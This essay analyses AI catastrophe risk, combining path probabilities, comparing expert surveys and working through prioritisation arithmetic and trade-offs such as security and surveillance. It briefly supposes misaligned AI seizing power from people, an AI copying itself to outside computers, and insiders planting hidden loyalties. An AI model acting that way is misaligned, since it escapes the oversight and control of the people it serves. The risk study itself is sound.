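Suppose the chance of a takeover is 5% in a healthy society and 20% in a badly weakened one, and there is a 30% chance that society will be badly weakened. The overall chance of a takeover is:

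(70% × 5%) + (30% × 20%) = 9.5%

Cutting the chance of a badly weakened society from 30% to 10% would lower the total to 6.5%, even without progress on alignment.

One harm can also reduce another. Bales notes that a dramatic accident might lead governments to regulate AI more carefully, but he sets such cases aside to study how things could go badly wrong. His argument therefore shows that the paths can make one another worse, but not that they usually would.

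Adding up the probabilities of the paths is also a mistake because the paths overlap. Suppose a forecaster gives sudden takeover a 10% chance and AI-enabled human takeover an 8% chance, and thinks that in half of the human takeovers the AI would later seize power from the humans. If the 10% includes those cases, the same 4 percentage points are in both figures, so the chance of at least one takeover is 14%, not 18%.

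### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median estimate was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some gave much higher figures. The question didn't specify a time period, and knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on civilisation.

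The choice of respondents can greatly change the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among people at a Harvard event who answered almost the same question before it began. People who are already worried about AI are more likely to go to such an event, but AI had also advanced a lot since 2023 and the wording was slightly different, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the audience.

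In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. A high figure is unsurprising from this group, since few people who think the danger is negligible choose to work on it. Some distinguished sharply between the two outcomes. One put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

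Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a broader panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who make new forecasts every month. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

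| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To combine these figures into a single forecast, we would need to know how likely each scenario is. Someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance, and expected slow progress otherwise, would put the risk by 2100 at 4%. If they gave rapid progress a 75% chance, their estimate would be 8%. *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier post about the panel, reported that the average expert gave a rapid scenario a 23% chance, but a reader who checked the full report disputed that summary.

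The experts also disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first.

### Which dangers experts put first

In August 2020, 75 of 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations answered a survey about how an AI catastrophe might happen. They had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate the chance that each of these scenarios was responsible:

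- A single hostile superintelligence takes over.
- Several AI systems seek influence and later turn on people.
- AI systems pursue easily measured goals until people lose some of their influence for good.
- AI contributes to a catastrophic war.
- People deliberately misuse AI.

The median estimates for these five were all between 10% and 12.5%. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%.

The researchers disagreed a lot despite these similar medians. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, while 96% of the researchers gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Their median confidence in their answers was also low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. About 69% said they had become less worried about the single superintelligence since entering the field, perhaps because they now expected something else to happen first.

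The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it came before ChatGPT and most of the detailed work on gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups. It also gives no estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10%, a scenario with a 12.5% share would have a 1.25% chance of happening.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give their answers, read one another's anonymous reasons and can then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

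For each risk, the experts estimated how severe the harm would be over the next five years. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments continued as they were, and once on the assumption that they took practical, cost-effective precautions. These are the average estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm for five risks related to the paths:

| Risk | Existing practices | With precautions |
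|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These estimates are high largely because the definition of catastrophe is broad. It includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. A cyberattack that cost $120 billion and killed nobody would qualify. The risk categories are broad too. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's summary page for the study, defines power centralisation to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which could happen without a coup.

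The order of the risks is uncertain because the range for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) overlaps heavily with the range for power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%). The dangerous capabilities category also partly repeats two others in the table, since it includes any ability that could cause mass harm, whether a person or a misaligned AI uses it.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Adding those chances would give at least 180%, which is impossible. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

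1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

But if the same events would cause most of the harms, the chance of at least one harm could be little more than 21.5%, the figure for the largest risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined estimate, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated.

A reader of *Prioritizing risks from AI*, the forum post announcing the study, asked whether the estimates would change much if they covered all causes instead of only AI. If they wouldn't, experts might be blaming AI for wars and attacks that would happen anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for both estimates, but for a much deadlier kind of catastrophe. With rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if progress was rapid and about 30%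 if it was slow.

Experts seem to expect smaller disasters to come from less dramatic causes. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event that would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, gave it 70%. The general public's estimate was 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems ranked next, ahead of transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

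The most likely cause of 50 deaths may be a poor guide to the most likely cause of a billion. In most years, road accidents kill far more people than nuclear weapons, but road accidents couldn't end civilisation. In an overview of AI misuse, the Center on Long-Term Risk ranks war as the biggest threat because it could do so much damage and has plausible routes to catastrophe.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam analyses 3,718 answers from AI researchers to the question "What worries you most about AI?" Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, 3.9% concentrated power and 1.0% disempowerment. One researcher dismissed a Skynet-like AI and worried instead about people using much less intelligent systems for their own benefit.

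Karanam presents this as a correction to headlines about human extinction. The result shows that extinction isn't most researchers' main worry, but not how likely they think it is. A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as the main worry because it is already happening. The 3.4% also leaves out another 4.0% who mentioned alignment and control and 2.0% who mentioned advanced AI, so worries related to powerful AI were more common than that figure alone.

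AI researchers can sound much more alarmed when they are asked a different question. In a new survey reported in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

### Why averaging the surveys doesn't work

The surveys measure different things, as a comparison of six of them shows:

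| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and governance researchers, 2020 | 75 | Each of five scenarios, assuming an existential catastrophe from AI | None | Medians of 10% to 12.5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | Median of 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | 34 to 163 per risk | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
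| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median of 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Expert panel | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median of 2% or 10%, depending on AI progress |
| Karanam | 3,718 | Existential risk is the main worry | None | 3.4% |

The 5%, 25% and 10% in this table are estimates of different things, so their average of about 13% isn't the probability of any particular outcome. The 10% estimate leaves out a bloodless takeover, which the other two include, and it is the only one that assumes rapid progress.

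The same group of people can give very different estimates for different outcomes. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier forecasting exercise, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, but only a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. For superforecasters, the figures were about 2.1% and 0.4%. The AI experts' estimate was almost six times the superforecasters' for the first outcome and almost eight times for the second.

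It isn't clear whether to believe superforecasters or specialists. Superforecasters have better records on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has a record of predicting events like these. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. But specialists may also understand a new danger sooner.

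Comparisons within one survey are more reliable than comparisons between surveys, because the respondents and the definition of catastrophe stay the same. The difference between the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for slow and rapid progress is therefore more informative than the difference between its figures and the summit's.

### From likelihood to priority

To compare how much extra work would help on different paths, multiply two numbers:

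risk removed = probability of the catastrophe × share of that probability the work removes

Suppose one path has a 10% chance of happening, and hundreds of people already work on it. An extra team might reduce the risk by a hundredth, or 0.1 percentage points. Another path has a 4% chance, but hardly anyone works on it. The same team might reduce that risk by a tenth, or 0.4 percentage points. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the team would do four times as much good working on the less likely path.

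The neglected path has an advantage because the first people to work on a problem can usually start with the easiest and most useful tasks. But some problems are neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on them. If the team could reduce the 4% risk by only 1/200 of its size, it would remove 0.02 percentage points, and it would do more good by working on the crowded path.

Severity also matters. Suppose the 10% path ends in extinction, while the 4% path ends in a dictatorship that might eventually fall. Someone who considered the dictatorship half as bad as extinction would count the 0.4 points as 0.2, which is still twice the benefit of working on the first path. They would switch to working on the first path only if they considered the dictatorship less than a quarter as bad.

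The summit survey asked whether people working on existential risks should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover averaged +0.78, with 43 of the 59 respondents wanting more effort, while takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Someone can consistently think misaligned AI is the greater danger and still want the next researcher to work on AI-enabled human takeover, because misalignment already gets more attention.

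The slight lean against more work on misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who didn't expect AI to be able to do nearly all jobs until after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work on misalignment, perhaps because they thought there was less time to solve it.

One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, then given them a reading list that promoted work on human takeover. The critic thought this group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. A defender of the survey replied that the organisers soon began ranking the readings by attendees' votes, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Both may be right. The survey is reasonable evidence of what one influential community wants, but weak evidence of what the whole field thinks.

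The question was also ambiguous. Some people may have assumed that more work on one problem meant less on another, while others may have voted for more work on almost everything. An average of −0.14 is too close to zero to support cutting work on misalignment.

In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts thought precautions would cut the chance of a catastrophe from competition by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%, but the chance of one from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often the ones best placed to profit from it, so their power reinforces itself. The researchers didn't specify the precautions or ask how much each would cost, so the study can't show which risk would be cheapest to reduce.

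### Measures that help on several paths

The calculation becomes more favourable when one measure reduces several risks. Suppose better computer security at AI companies would cut a 10% risk of misaligned takeover by a fiftieth, a 3% risk of human takeover by a tenth and a 2% risk of a catastrophic attack by a twentieth. The total reduction would be:

0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6 percentage points

This slightly overstates the benefit if some futures belong to more than one path, but a measure that looks unimpressive on each path alone could still be one of the best available.

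Computer security is a good candidate because it could stop terrorists from stealing a model, an insider from giving it a hidden loyalty, or an AI from copying itself to outside computers. Saeri and colleagues make a similar argument for other safeguards built into AI systems. The same model might help people write disinformation, attack a power grid or develop a weapon, so changing the model can reduce all three dangers.

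Such safeguards would do much less about gradual disempowerment. Chin points out that its cause is AI that can do useful work, which is what customers want. Most of the prevention would have to come later, from decisions about how society uses AI and how people without jobs get an income. People would have to prevent a sudden takeover mainly before they finished building the dangerous system. Biological attacks allow action at both stages, since developers can limit what a model will help with and public health agencies can prepare to contain an outbreak.

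Keeping hospitals, power grids and government offices able to run without AI would help in the later stage of several paths. It would limit the damage from a cyberattack, make a threat to cut off a misbehaving AI more believable, and let people take tasks back if they had delegated too much. But companies would have to pay for staff and equipment they rarely used, and competitors that didn't would have lower costs.

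Competition causes the same problem for AI developers. A company that delays a model to make it safer loses customers, while everyone shares the benefit. Experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing the risks, but considered users and the public the most vulnerable. Rules that applied to every developer would make being careful less of a disadvantage, which could reduce the pressure to release a misaligned system or replace human workers too quickly. However, one country's rules wouldn't bind rival countries.

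### Measures that work against each other

Some measures that reduce one risk increase another. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of surveillance to find terrorists who might use AI. A government could monitor laboratories, computer purchases and private messages, then gradually turn the same system against journalists and political opponents.

Suppose this surveillance would lower the chance of a catastrophic attack from 3% to 1% but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 3%. The surveillance would reduce the total risk by one percentage point, assuming the two outcomes don't overlap. But if the dictatorship would be more than twice as bad as the attack, perhaps because people could recover from the attack, it would do more harm than good.

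Critch and Tsimerman note that preventing the death of humanity requires someone with the power to do so. A single government with that power could act more quickly, but fewer people would be able to stop it from abusing the power. Sharing the power among many countries makes abuse harder, but one of them might fail to act.

Merging the leading AI projects and giving everyone free access to powerful AI are opposite answers to this problem, and each makes a different danger worse.

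A measure can be designed to reduce the conflict. Laboratories that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus without recording what everyone else reads or says. Requiring a court to approve any request to see the customer's records would make the system less useful to a future dictator while still letting investigators pursue a suspicious order.
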